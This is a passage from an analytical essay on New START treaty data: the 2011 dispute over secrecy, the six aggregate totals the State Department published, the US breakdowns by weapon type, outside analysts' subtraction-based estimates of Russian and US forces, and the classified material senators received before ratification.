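Russia's reluctance seems to predate New START. The analyst Kristensen recalls in *New START Data Exchange* being told that the United States gave out START I data on request, rather than publishing it, because Russia objected to publication. If so, the end of START I gave Moscow a chance to drop a practice it had never liked. The consent rule also stopped outsiders from tracking new Russian missiles garrison by garrison, but no Russian negotiator gives that as a reason in the cables.

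They also don't show what persuaded the United States to give way between November 2009 and the signing in April 2010. Other issues were probably more important to both sides. Podvig's *Some details of the New START* (2011), published on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, examines another set of leaked cables, obtained by two Swiss newspapers. In November 2009 the negotiators were still arguing over whether to allow 800 delivery vehicles or 500, and the two presidents apparently had to step in to settle on 700. The United States wanted to keep its inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, which Russia refused, and the two sides disagreed about how to mention missile defense. American negotiators may have given up public access to Russian data to make progress on these points, but this is a guess, and no published document records such a trade.

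According to Kristensen, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said publicly early on that the parties would exchange the total number of warheads each deployed on its ICBMs and SLBMs, and that this number would be publicly available. Her statement matches the American position in the cables, but it concerned totals and did not explain why the base-by-base data would no longer be public.

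### The dispute of 2011

The two governments made their first exchange in March 2011. When Kristensen asked to see the data, an American official replied, "All exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release." The official added that the government might publish some very general numbers but had not decided, and that nothing would come out for at least six months.

This answer went further than the treaty required. Paragraph 7 allowed Washington to publish the totals immediately, and the administration's commentary for the Senate had said they could be released to the public. Gottemoeller had promised the warhead total. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked how the official's position could be called transparent and noted that the United States was free to release detailed information about its own forces.

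Podvig called the policy scandalous. He asked the government to publish, as soon as each exchange took place, both countries' totals and the American declaration, except for the items protected by paragraph 6. He saw little reason to classify the declaration, since the United States had already sent it to Russia, the country with the most obvious military interest in it.

Kristensen was more concerned about other nuclear powers. The United States and Russia hoped to bring more of them into arms control, and he argued that this would be harder if the two largest arsenals became less visible. He made this case to both governments in a joint letter to Gottemoeller and the Russian ambassador, Sergey Kislyak. According to Kristensen, the signatories included William Perry, a former secretary of defense, Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Linton Brooks, the chief American negotiator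 of START I. They asked both countries to keep publishing the numbers and locations of their delivery vehicles and warheads. Brooks knew what had been disclosed under START I, and he evidently did not think the disclosures had done the United States much harm.

A reader of Podvig's website, artjomh, gave the fullest defense of the secrecy. He argued that the treaty existed to make the two governments transparent to each other, and that they owed nothing similar to curious civilians. He said the public needed the totals and the general nuclear doctrine to vote sensibly, but did not benefit from knowing the dimensions of a Minuteman III's second stage. He compared the detailed data to the secret part of a defense budget, which a few elected representatives examine on the public's behalf.

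Podvig answered that the budget comparison favored openness, because a government's accounts should be public so that the few people who read them can check them. He had heard officials argue seriously that the public should have no say in nuclear decisions, and he did not trust elected overseers in either country to restrain such officials alone. He added that openness sets a standard for other countries, since Americans and Russians would both like to know how many warheads China has.

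Artjomh was right about the technical data, since public debate seems unlikely to depend on the measurements of a rocket stage. But the data published under START I also included how many missiles of each type were at each base, which citizens need to know to see what their government is buying, keeping and scrapping. Artjomh also suggested that some ambiguity can protect a country, citing Israel. That argument doesn't apply easily to New START, because the United States and Russia had removed most of the ambiguity between themselves. Secrecy could create uncertainty only for everyone else, including the states they wanted to bring into arms control.

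The State Department published the totals in June 2011, about three months after the first exchange and sooner than the official had suggested. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, called the result "slim picking", because the fact sheet contained only six numbers:

| 5 February 2011 | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 521 | 882 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,537 | 1,800 |
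| Launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed | 865 | 1,124 |

The last START I fact sheets had listed each country's weapons by type. Under New START, readers could see that Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers, but not how many were SS-18s with up to ten warheads and how many were single-warhead missiles. Kristensen judged that the public lost more information about Russian forces than about American ones, since the United States disclosed a good deal about its arsenal in other ways. He welcomed the more realistic warhead totals, however.

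Podvig wrote in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that he was disappointed too, but conceded that the six numbers were what the treaty provided for. American officials had assured him that they were working on releasing the detailed data for U.S. forces, and they began releasing it later that year. He predicted that Russia would not do the same.

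## The United States publishes its own breakdown, 2011–2022

The second set of totals came out on 25 October 2011, and again readers could learn very little from the six numbers. American deployed missiles and bombers had fallen from 882 in February to 822 in September. Over the same period, Russia's deployed warheads had risen by 29, putting it back above the limit of 1,550, while its deployed missiles and bombers had fallen by five. Kristensen (2011), in *New START Data*, could only guess at the reasons. He thought the American drop probably came from old bombers losing their nuclear equipment, and that new RS-24 missiles with three warheads each accounted for part of the Russian rise.

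On 1 December 2011 the State Department used its right under Article VII to publish more data on American forces. According to its notice, which the website beSpacific reproduced in *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011), a summary table on the department's website listed American weapons by type. Anyone who wanted the complete unclassified file, which gave a base-by-base breakdown, had to request it from the arms control bureau, as with the START I data. Kristensen (2012) posted the full file on his organization's site because the government released the pieces at different times and did not make all of them easy to find online.

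The first breakdown cast doubt on his guess about the bombers. Kristensen (2011) reported that the 822 consisted of 448 ICBMs, 249 submarine missiles and 125 bombers. For February, he had assumed 450 ICBMs and 288 submarine missiles, enough to fill twelve submarines, which left 144 bombers. If those February figures were right, submarine missiles accounted for 39 of the drop of 60, and bombers for only 19. The department had released only totals for February, so outsiders could not check his figures.

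### The figures for 1 March 2012

The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012), a fact sheet of 1 June, divided the 812 American deployed missiles and bombers into 449 ICBMs, 241 submarine missiles and 122 bombers. It also listed the launchers and bombers that were not deployed:

| 1 March 2012 | Deployed | Non-deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III launchers | 449 | 57 |
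| Peacekeeper launchers | 0 | 51 |
| Trident II submarine tubes | 241 | 95 |
| B-2A bombers | 11 | 9 |
| B-52G bombers | 36 | 0 |
| B-52H bombers | 75 | 16 |
| Total | 812 | 228 |

The two columns add up to 1,040, the American figure for the third treaty limit, so readers could check the totals against their parts. The fact sheet also listed 181 spare Trident IIs and 324 spare ICBMs, which none of the three limits covered. The spare ICBMs included 58 Peacekeepers that the Air Force had retired by 2005 but never destroyed.

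The file available on request gave locations. On the day of the count, the submarines based at Kings Bay, Georgia, carried 97 missiles. Each submarine had 24 tubes, so this was enough to fill four submarines with one missile left over, and a fifth was presumably loading or unloading. The submarines based at Bangor, Washington, carried the other 144 missiles, enough to fill exactly six. Kristensen concluded from two successive sets of data that the number of American submarines ready to deploy at any one time might be closer to ten than to the twelve, out of 14, that analysts had widely assumed was normal.

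The strangest entry was the 36 deployed B-52Gs, retired aircraft with no nuclear mission that were in storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. They still had the equipment that made them count under the treaty. The treaty allowed bombers to be deployed only at certain bases, so the full file listed them as deployed at Minot, North Dakota, which had no B-52Gs. The Air Force's Global Strike Command explained that it had them "assigned to Minot and as visiting" Davis-Monthan. Including them raised the U.S. count of deployed bombers from 86 to 122. It also made the warhead total 36 too high, since each deployed bomber counted as one warhead.

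### Which reductions were real

Six months later, the breakdown showed that an apparent reduction in deployed American missiles and bombers came from a drop in the number of B-52Gs. Between March and September 2012, the deployed total fell from 812 to 806, and the total that included non-deployed launchers fell from 1,040 to 1,034. The U.S. State Department's table of 30 November 2012 listed 30 B-52Gs, six fewer than before. Without the B-52Gs, the United States had 776 deployed missiles and bombers on both dates. In September that number included two fewer submarine missiles, one fewer B-2A and three more B-52Hs than in March, the kind of change that occurs as submarines and aircraft go in and out of maintenance. Kristensen (2012), in *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty*, concluded that the United States had not yet begun to reduce its actual deployed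 force.

Nobody outside the two governments could do the same calculation for Russia from official figures. Over the same six months, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers fell from 494 to 491 and its warheads rose from 1,492 to 1,499. Either change could have come from new missiles, scrapped missiles or a submarine in dry dock.

By 2019 the American numbers had changed much more. The U.S. State Department's table for that March had the same layout, so readers could compare it line by line with the one for 2012:

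| | 1 March 2012 | 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed ICBMs | 449 | 398 |
| ICBM launchers | 557 | 454 |
| Deployed submarine missiles | 241 | 209 |
| Submarine launch tubes | 336 | 280 |
| Deployed nuclear bombers | 122 | 49 |
| All nuclear bombers counted | 147 | 66 |
| Bombers converted to non-nuclear weapons | 0 | 41 |

Most of the ICBM launchers removed from the count were silos that were already empty. The number of deployed ICBMs did fall, but the Air Force could reverse the cut. Kristensen (2018), in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*, explains that the Air Force took 50 missiles out of their silos, stored them, and kept the silos ready to reload. The Navy disabled four tubes on each of its 14 submarines, which accounts for the whole drop of 56 submarine launchers. The number of missiles aboard also depended on how many submarines were in overhaul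 on the day of the count. The bomber count fell by more than half, but Kristensen judged that about as many bombers had nuclear missions in 2018 as in 2011.

Russia disputed some of these reductions. In February 2018 its Foreign Ministry objected that the United States had stopped counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52Hs after converting them in ways Russia could not confirm, according to *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. It also objected to the renaming of four training silos, which removed them from the count. Anyone could find the 56 launchers and 41 bombers in the American tables. Adding back all 101 disputed items would have brought the American total to 901, against a limit of 800. But the tables could not show whether the Navy and the Air Force had done the conversions properly. Russian inspectors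 had to judge that from what they could see of the launchers and aircraft.

### What stayed hidden

The early breakdowns did not divide the warheads among ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers. Kristensen estimated the division for March 2012 by subtraction. The total was 1,737 warheads, including 122 for the 122 bombers. He thought the ICBMs carried between 450 and 500, because some Minuteman IIIs still had more than one. That left roughly 1,115 to 1,165 for the submarines. He also had to estimate how many warheads the submarines at each base carried, so the full file evidently omitted those numbers too, although Russia received them.

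The uncertainty ended when the Air Force finished reducing its ICBMs to one warhead each, which *US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* (Kristensen, 2015) dates to June 2014. From then on each ICBM and each bomber counted as exactly one warhead, and the rest had to be on submarines. *United States nuclear forces, 2016* (2016) gives a total of 1,538 warheads for September 2015, with 1,012 of them on 236 submarine missiles, though the published data still did not specify the submarine figure. The number of warheads at each ICBM base was also no longer much of a secret, since it equaled the number of deployed missiles there.

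It's less clear whether the government ever published the division itself. In January 2018 Kristensen wrote that the new data showed 945 warheads on submarine missiles. He may have found that number in the full file or calculated it by subtraction (1,393 − 399 − 49). The summary table for March 2019 still had no line for submarine warheads. Either way, the change in how the United States loaded its missiles was enough to reveal the number.

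The summary tables contained no coordinates or unique identifiers, which the treaty kept confidential. Readers could count the Minuteman IIIs but could not track a particular missile from a silo to a depot and back.

### Dates, delays and the last release

The State Department settled into a routine of publishing both countries' totals first and the American breakdown a few months later. Its U.S. State Department index and the fact sheets themselves give most of these dates:

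| Forces as of | Totals published | US breakdown published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2011 | 25 October 2011 | 1 December 2011 |
| 1 March 2012 | 6 April 2012 | 1 June 2012 |
| 1 September 2012 | 3 October 2012 | 30 November 2012 |
| 1 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 | 1 July 2013 |
| 1 September 2014 | October 2014 | 1 January 2015 |
| 1 March 2017 | April 2017 | 3 July 2017 |

The first breakdowns appeared three months after the date they described, about the same delay as under START I, and the delay later grew to about four months. Until a new breakdown appeared, analysts used the previous one. When only the totals for March 2021 were available, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) assumed the same numbers of ICBMs and bombers as in September 2020. On that basis, FAS's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* (2021) estimates 909 warheads on submarines.

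The practice began under President Obama and went on under President Trump. ExchangeMonitor's *Latest New START Release Breaks Down ICBM, SLBM, Bomber Types* (2017) reports the July 2017 release, which followed the usual pattern. The Trump administration was generally reluctant to disclose nuclear information. Kristensen and Korda (2023), in *United States nuclear forces*, note that it stopped publishing the number of warheads dismantled each year. The treaty breakdown may have continued because officials had to compile the data for Russia every six months anyway.

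The last breakdown is harder to date than the first. FAS's *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* (2022), written after the March 2022 totals came out, uses ICBM and bomber numbers from September 2021 and says the full American file for March was expected that summer. September 2021 is therefore the latest date for which a published breakdown is reasonably certain. Publication of the totals continued for at least another year. For 1 September 2022, the United States declared 659 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,420 warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Those were the last figures from a completed exchange, although the United States voluntarily published numbers for its own forces again in May 2023.

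### Whether Russia followed

In December 2011 Kristensen wrote that the pressure was "now squarely on Russia" to publish its own breakdown. He asked why the Kremlin should keep the information from everyone else if it could give it to the Pentagon. He could also point to a May 2010 statement by Andrei Nesterenko of the Russian Foreign Ministry, who said that Russia could consider publishing its total numbers of deployed delivery vehicles and warheads once New START was in force. But Nesterenko promised only to consider it, and he mentioned only totals.

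Russia "continued to abstain" from releasing its full unclassified data, according to Kristensen (2015) in *Russian nuclear forces*. In January 2018, after the United States had been publishing its breakdowns for more than six years, Kristensen still found no official detailed data on how Russia had adjusted its forces.

Russia eventually published figures too, but only totals. Global Times' *Russia publishes data on Russian, U.S. strategic offensive arms under New START* (2021) reports that it released both countries' totals on 24 May 2021, after the United States had made them public. In October 2022 it released the latest totals before the United States did, which Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) calls somewhat unusual. TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022) shows that the Foreign Ministry attached its old objections about the converted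 bombers, submarine tubes and training silos. Russia may have published early to get those objections into the news alongside the numbers.

It isn't surprising that the pressure failed. Kristensen observed that the news media had completely missed the first American breakdown, so few people were in a position to demand a Russian one. The United States also had little to bargain with, because Russia received the full American data through the treaty and would have lost nothing if Washington had stopped publishing. Russia had also already argued for confidentiality during the negotiations.

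Western governments later tried to use their openness against Russia more directly. In May 2023 the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, claimed that only Western countries were transparent about their nuclear weapons. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called this "frankly hypocritical", according to *Russian Foreign Ministry* (2023), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said that the American figures broke the treaty's counting rules and that nobody could verify the British and French ones. He was right that no treaty let Russia inspect British or French forces. His complaint about the American figures was weaker, because Russian inspectors had been able to check them until inspections stopped in April 2020.

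The better arguments for publishing did not depend on Russia doing the same. In 2023 the State Department told reporters that openness among nuclear powers reduces the risk of misperception and costly arms races (*Pressing Russia, US Shares Nuclear Warhead Data Under Treaty*, The Moscow Times). Teasdale argues in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension* that publishing shows American commitment to reducing nuclear risk even while Russia uses the treaty as leverage. Both arguments are hard to test. The benefit to Americans is easier to see, because they could use the data to judge their own government. In 2012 Kristensen used the American data alone to show that the Pentagon was in no hurry to make real cuts.

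Publishing the breakdown seems to have done little harm. Only the public and countries outside the treaty learned anything new, and their information on how many submarines had missiles aboard was three or four months old. But it left the public with more detail about U.S. forces than Russian ones. In September 2015 Russia declared 1,648 deployed warheads, 111 more than in 2011. Kristensen argued that Russia was replacing old missiles with new ones rather than building up its forces, but he had no official Russian figures by missile type to support this.

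## What the published totals revealed beside independent estimates

To estimate Russian forces under New START, outside analysts had to combine the three aggregate totals with the old START I data and whatever they could find in satellite images and the Russian press.

| | US deployed | US warheads | US in all | Russia deployed | Russia warheads | Russia in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 1,124 | 521 | 1,537 | 865 |
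| 1 March 2012 | 812 | 1,737 | 1,040 | 494 | 1,492 | 881 |
| 1 September 2012 | 806 | 1,722 | 1,034 | 491 | 1,499 | 884 |
| 1 March 2013 | 792 | 1,654 | 1,028 | 492 | 1,480 | 900 |
| 1 September 2014 | 794 | 1,642 | 912 | 528 | 1,643 | 911 |
| 1 September 2022 | 659 | 1,420 | 800 | 540 | 1,549 | 759 |

These are the figures the U.S. State Department published. "Deployed" means deployed missiles and bombers, and "in all" means launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The American count fell by 380 warheads between the first date and the last. Russia's count rose much higher in between but ended only 12 warheads above where it started. In March 2016, Russia was 185 warheads above the limit that would take effect two years later (Kristensen 2016, *New START Data Shows Russian Increases and US Decreases*).

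### What subtraction could show

The simplest calculation gives the number of launchers and bombers that were not deployed. In February 2011 Russia declared 865 launchers and bombers in total, and 521 deployed missiles and bombers. Since each deployed missile sits in one launcher and each deployed bomber appears once in both totals, 865 − 521 = 344 launchers and bombers were not deployed.

Kristensen made this calculation when the totals came out and thought the 344 were mainly retired ICBMs. That can't be quite right, because neither total counted missiles outside launchers. Most of the 344 must have been empty silos, trucks and submarine tubes, along with launchers used for tests and training.

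By March 2012 the difference had grown to 387. Podvig, writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), could account for about 280 of them:

- almost 90 silos for the SS-19, an older missile with six warheads, and about 50 for the SS-18
- 60 tubes on three old Project 941 submarines
- 32 tubes on two new submarines that had no missiles yet
- 48 tubes on three submarines in overhaul

He attributed the rest to test and training launchers, test bombers and similar equipment. A year later he co-wrote a UNIDIR study, *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (Patton, Podvig and Schell 2013), that gave a different breakdown. It estimated that Russia had about 90 mobile launchers waiting at sites for conversion or scrapping, and only about 45 launchers for tests and training. The subtraction gave the exact size of the group, but analysts had to guess what was in it.

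Some changes in the totals matched known events. Russia's overall total rose from 884 to 900 between September 2012 and March 2013. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013) pointed out that the submarine *Vladimir Monomakh* had entered the water in December, when its 16 tubes began to count.

Kristensen estimated the warheads on American submarines for September 2011 using the same kind of subtraction as for March 2012. He subtracted 125 warheads for bombers and about 500 for the 448 ICBMs from the published total of 1,790. That left about 1,165, which he rounded to 1,200, or between four and five warheads on each of the 249 missiles aboard.

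Only the 500 ICBM warheads were an estimate, but any error in that number would have shifted the submarine figure by the same amount. If the ICBMs had carried 550 warheads, the submarines would have had 50 fewer. Assuming that every deployed ICBM carried at least one warhead, the submarines could have had no more than 1,790 − 125 − 448 = 1,217. A published total of AI chips would allow similar subtractions.

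An estimate that closely matched the published total did not always rest on correct assumptions. For February 2011, Kristensen had estimated 500 warheads on ICBMs and 1,152 on submarines, four on each of 288 missiles. The sum, 1,652, was within four warheads of the official total after he subtracted from that total one warhead for each of the 144 bombers he assumed. But the September breakdown showed only 249 missiles aboard the submarines. If the number was similar in February, he had assumed too many missiles and too few warheads on each, and the two errors cancelled out.

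### Why the Russian totals fit many different forces

Podvig also estimated that the 494 deployed missiles and bombers Russia declared for March 2012 consisted of 332 ICBMs, 96 submarine missiles and 66 bombers. He was fairly sure about the submarines, because he knew which ones were in overhaul. For the ICBMs, he had to assume the number of each type and the number of warheads on each missile.

The table below sets his estimate beside another force, made up here by changing some of his ICBM assumptions.

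| | Podvig's estimate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| SS-18, ten warheads each | 55 | 58 |
| SS-19, six warheads each | 35 | 40 |
| Topol, one warhead each | 150 | 142 |
| Topol-M, one warhead each | 74 | 74 |
| RS-24 | 18, six warheads each | 18, three warheads each |
| Submarine missiles, 336 warheads together | 96 | 96 |
| Bombers, counted as one warhead each | 66 | 66 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 494 | 494 |
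| Warheads | 1,494 | 1,492 |

Russia declared 1,492 warheads, so the alternative fits slightly better than Podvig's estimate, which he knew was two warheads too high. The closer fit doesn't make the alternative more likely to be true, because many other combinations also fit and the totals can't show which is right. The number of warheads on the RS-24 was in doubt. Kristensen gave it three in 2011, while Podvig used six because he had read that Russia listed six in the data exchange.

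The Russian totals barely changed between March and September 2012, but the underlying force probably changed more. For September, Patton and colleagues estimated 312 ICBMs with 1,032 warheads, 20 missiles and 60 warheads fewer than Podvig had estimated for March. But another submarine had come out of overhaul, and its 16 missiles, with four warheads each, offset almost the whole drop.

Podvig disliked the secrecy but doubted that such details mattered militarily. He wrote that nobody should seriously care whether Russia had 50 SS-18s or 55. He thought the numbers mattered for holding governments to account. He was probably right about five missiles, but a larger shift between ten-warhead missiles in silos and single-warhead missiles on trucks would matter more. That is why START I limited heavy and mobile missiles separately.

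### How the Nuclear Notebook makes its estimates

The best-known independent estimates appear in the Nuclear Notebook, a column that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1987. Kristensen and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists write it using government statements, budgets, treaty data, press and industry reports, and commercial satellite images. They check each figure against several sources and, when they can, talk privately with officials. They also draw on year-end interviews in which Russian generals sometimes mention how many new missiles their units received.

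Satellite images show silos, submarines, garages and construction work, which analysts can compare with the treaty data. An image from 20 August 2011 showed three American missile submarines at Bangor, one of them in dry dock, and apparently another at a nearby shipyard. But the treaty data for 1 September did not show two completely empty submarines on the west coast. Kristensen concluded that either the crew of one had loaded it in the meantime or the submarine at the shipyard belonged to Kings Bay, on the east coast.

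Images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the authors have to assume a number, and for Russia they chose it with the treaty limit in mind. Their force table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), lists 40 SS-18s that could carry 400 warheads. It assumes five on each missile instead of ten, which makes 200. The calculation for submarines runs as follows:

1. Russia has 13 missile submarines, eight of the Borei class and five of the older Delta IV class, with 16 missiles each.
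2. The authors assume that one of each class is in overhaul, which leaves seven and four.
3. They assume four warheads per missile, although the Borei's missile can carry six.
4. The result is 448 warheads on the Boreis and 256 on the Delta IVs, or 704 together.

The independent estimate of 1,796 deployed strategic warheads includes 892 on ICBMs and about 200 at bomber bases. The total depends on assumed warhead loadings, so it is less precise than it looks.

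### Why the estimates and the totals differ

The Notebook's warhead figures are usually well above the treaty's:

| | Published total | Notebook estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Russian deployed missiles and bombers, February 2011 | 521 | 534 |
| US warheads, September 2015 | 1,538 | about 1,750 in early 2016 |
| US warheads, 2023 | 1,419 | about 1,770 in 2024 |
| Russian warheads, September 2022 | 1,549 | about 1,718 in early 2025 |

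The first row shows a real error of 13. Kristensen thought some Russian submarines had carried fewer missiles than he had assumed, or the mix of ICBMs was slightly different. His estimate of the warheads on Russian missiles was off by 122. The other differences come mostly from definitions.

Bombers are the main reason the independent estimates exceed the treaty totals. New START counted one warhead for each deployed bomber, while the Nuclear Notebook counts the weapons stored at bomber bases, because crews could load them quickly. In the Notebook's 2024 edition, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues counted 400 American warheads on ICBMs, about 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and 100 bombs in Europe, or about 1,770 in all. Common Dreams (2024), which reprinted that edition, gives the cuts since 2011, which imply a treaty total of 1,419 warheads.

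The estimate for missiles alone is 1,370, so the treaty total leaves 49 for bombers. That is the number of deployed nuclear bombers the United States declared in 2019. Replacing those 49 with the Notebook's 300 bomber weapons and adding the bombs in Europe gives 1,770. The two counts therefore agree about the missiles. But the Notebook made its estimate with the official total available, so this doesn't show how accurate the estimate would have been without it.

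Submarines in overhaul cause smaller differences and can make the treaty totals change suddenly. The Notebook assumes an average number of loaded submarines, while the treaty counted the missiles aboard on a single day. Between September 2011 and March 2012, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers fell from 516 to 494, and its warheads from 1,566 to 1,492. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) traced most of the decline to one submarine, the *Ekaterinburg*, which had gone into overhaul. With 16 missiles and four warheads on each, it would explain the loss of 16 of the 22 missiles and bombers, and 64 of the 74 warheads.

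The American count could rise for the same reason. US deployed warheads went from 1,585 in March 2014 to 1,642 that September. For March, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported 778 deployed missiles and bombers, of which 449 were ICBMs and 89 were bombers. That leaves 240 missiles on submarines, and by September there were 260. The breakdown shows that the Navy had more missiles loaded on the day of the count, but a reader with only the totals might have suspected a build-up.

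Warheads in storage account for a much larger difference between the treaty total and a country's whole arsenal. In early 2016 the Notebook estimated that the United States had about 2,740 warheads in storage, more than it had deployed, and another 2,340 retired ones waiting to be dismantled.

### Estimates of Russian forces without official data

Under START I, the public could see which missiles Russia had removed and from which bases. In early 2008, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2008) reported from newly released treaty data that Russia had about 60 fewer launchers than a year earlier. Russia had withdrawn all the Topols from its base at Kansk and begun to close the SS-19 division at Kozelsk. After 2009, analysts had to infer such changes from press reports and satellite images. The old data remained a useful starting point, but it became less useful as Russia replaced its missiles.

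The New START totals limited how far the estimates could drift. An analyst who overlooked a new regiment would probably find that their sum no longer matched the published total. This check ended when Russia stopped providing data in 2023. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) wrote that analysts had worked backward from the totals to estimate how Russia divided its deployed forces, and that confidence in the estimates was falling. Russia had also blocked foreign access to several websites they used to consult.

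The estimate of Russia's deployed strategic warheads rose from 1,718 in 2025 to 1,796 in 2026, but Russia did not necessarily deploy 78 more. Part of the rise came from assuming that a third SS-18 regiment at Dombarovskiy was still active. The estimate for submarines rose by 64 warheads, as many as one more loaded submarine would carry.

The new figures also exceed the treaty limit of 1,550 warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that Russia has stayed within the limit, and they chose the loadings of several missiles to fit. Yet they estimate 892 warheads on ICBMs and 704 on submarines, a total of 1,596, which is 46 over the limit. Counting one more for each of the roughly 54 bombers in service brings the total to 1,650. A year earlier, the estimate for missiles alone was 1,510.

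The most likely explanation is that the estimate is off by about a hundred warheads, a small error for outside researchers. But that error is far too large for the estimate to show whether Russia is keeping to the limit, because Russia's last declared total was only one warhead below it.

In March 2026, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, announced that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including stored ones. It said 2,600 were strategic and "up to 2,000" were for shorter-range weapons. The US government had not disclosed such an estimate for more than thirty years, so this was a rare chance to check the independent estimates.

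The Notebook's 2025 total of 4,309 warheads was fairly close, but its split between strategic and shorter-range weapons was less so. Its strategic figure, which included deployed and stored warheads, was 2,832, about 9 percent higher than Strategic Command's. Its shorter-range figure, 1,477, may have been much too low. The 2026 edition lowered the strategic figure to 2,606 and raised the shorter-range figure to 1,794.

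Strategic Command could also be wrong. Kristensen and colleagues warn that the US military tends to prefer high, worst-case estimates, and that governments and researchers may keep repeating each other's figures until they look independently confirmed. In April 2026, for example, the Congressional Research Service (2026) gave Congress the Notebook's 2025 figure of 1,718 deployed warheads. The tables in the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, summarize findings that the same authors published in the Notebook. Similar numbers in all three publications would therefore reflect a single estimate.

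Even so, the authors trust their figures for Russia more than those for China, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea, which have published less. They trust their figures for the United States, Britain and France most.

### UNIDIR's model declarations for five countries

The UNIDIR study of 2013 tested how much of a New START declaration outsiders could write themselves. Patton and colleagues took the treaty's format and filled it in for the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. They described each country's forces as of 1 September 2012, base by base, and left out only the section on inspections. For Russia and the United States they used the official totals. The others are estimates:

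| | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 60 | 48 | 491 | 24 | 806 |
| Warheads counted on them | 0 | 288 | 1,499 | 88 | 1,722 |
| Launchers and bombers in all | 109 | 64 | 884 | 64 | 1,034 |

China's figure is zero because it apparently stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so none counted as deployed under the treaty's definitions. The study estimated that China had about 180 warheads for its operational weapons. The French figure is a maximum, six warheads on each of 48 missiles, though France had said that some carried fewer. The British figure is low because only two of Britain's four submarines had missiles aboard that day. The warhead line is therefore a poor guide to the relative size of the arsenals.

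The paper found most of what a declaration contains in public sources, including the location of most bases and the main characteristics of the missiles. It generally could not find the number of spare missiles, the number of warheads at each base or the unique identifiers. Of these, it considered only the number of spare missiles important for public transparency.

Podvig, writing on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2013), called the American habit of deleting coordinates "a bit silly" because anyone could find the silos on Google Earth. He added that Russian parents discussed their sons' military service on internet forums in such detail that a reader could learn which missile regiments were active, how to reach them and their commanders' mobile numbers.

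The study is less convincing as evidence that Russia's secrecy hid little, because its Russian declaration relied heavily on official data. Patton and colleagues began with the START I figures for July 2009, then used the New START totals to settle doubtful cases. For example, they did not know how many SS-18s were in the silos at Uzhur, in Siberia. They chose 20 because the totals suggested about 50 nationwide, and they had already placed 30 at Dombarovskiy.

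The independent estimate assumed that 20 missiles at Kozelsk were still in their silos but no longer had warheads. If those missiles had carried their usual six warheads each, Russia would have had 120 more. The estimate also left out 27 missiles at Irkutsk and Novosibirsk, in regiments that still seemed to have them. Including them would have raised the Russian total to 518, above the 491 that Russia had declared. These choices were reasonable, but there would have been much less to guide them without the official totals.

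They also argued that publication would be safe, since Russia and the United States had exchanged such data for more than twenty years without harm to their forces. That experience shows that two rivals can share the data with each other. The US breakdown is better evidence that publication is safe, though it left out the most sensitive entries.

China was the hardest case, because only some of its bases could be found. Some writers claimed that it had hidden a large missile force in tunnels, and Podvig hoped that a detailed Chinese declaration of spare missiles would end the speculation. Unless inspectors could check the declaration, it might not have persuaded people who already distrusted China. In 2021 independent analysts using open sources discovered three fields where China was building at least 300 silos, according to the Arms Control Association. They could count the silos in satellite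 images but could not tell how many would hold missiles.

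## What senators could see before ratifying New START

US senators had to vote on New START once, while outside analysts could make rough estimates of Russian forces and revise them later. Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. To judge whether the treaty's limits were verifiable, a senator needed to know how well American satellites and other sources could find, for example, a truck-mounted missile in a Siberian forest. Publishing the answer would have shown Russia which launchers it could hide and how, so senators had to hear it in secret.

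### What the Senate received

President Obama sent the treaty to the Senate on 13 May 2010. The public package, printed as the White House's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), contained the treaty, its Protocol, three annexes, the State Department's commentary and three non-binding statements. The Senate received most of the classified material over the following months. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report on the treaty, also titled *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), contains the fullest public list of that material.

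| Material | Date | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Classified ten-year plan for US nuclear weapons | 13 May | several committees of Congress (the public got a fact sheet) |
| National Intelligence Estimate on monitoring the treaty | 30 June | all senators |
| State Department report on verifiability | July | Foreign Relations and other key committees |
| Classified summary of the negotiations on missile defense | 3 August | Foreign Relations Committee |
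| Classified letters from the leaders of the Intelligence Committee | by 1 October | all senators |

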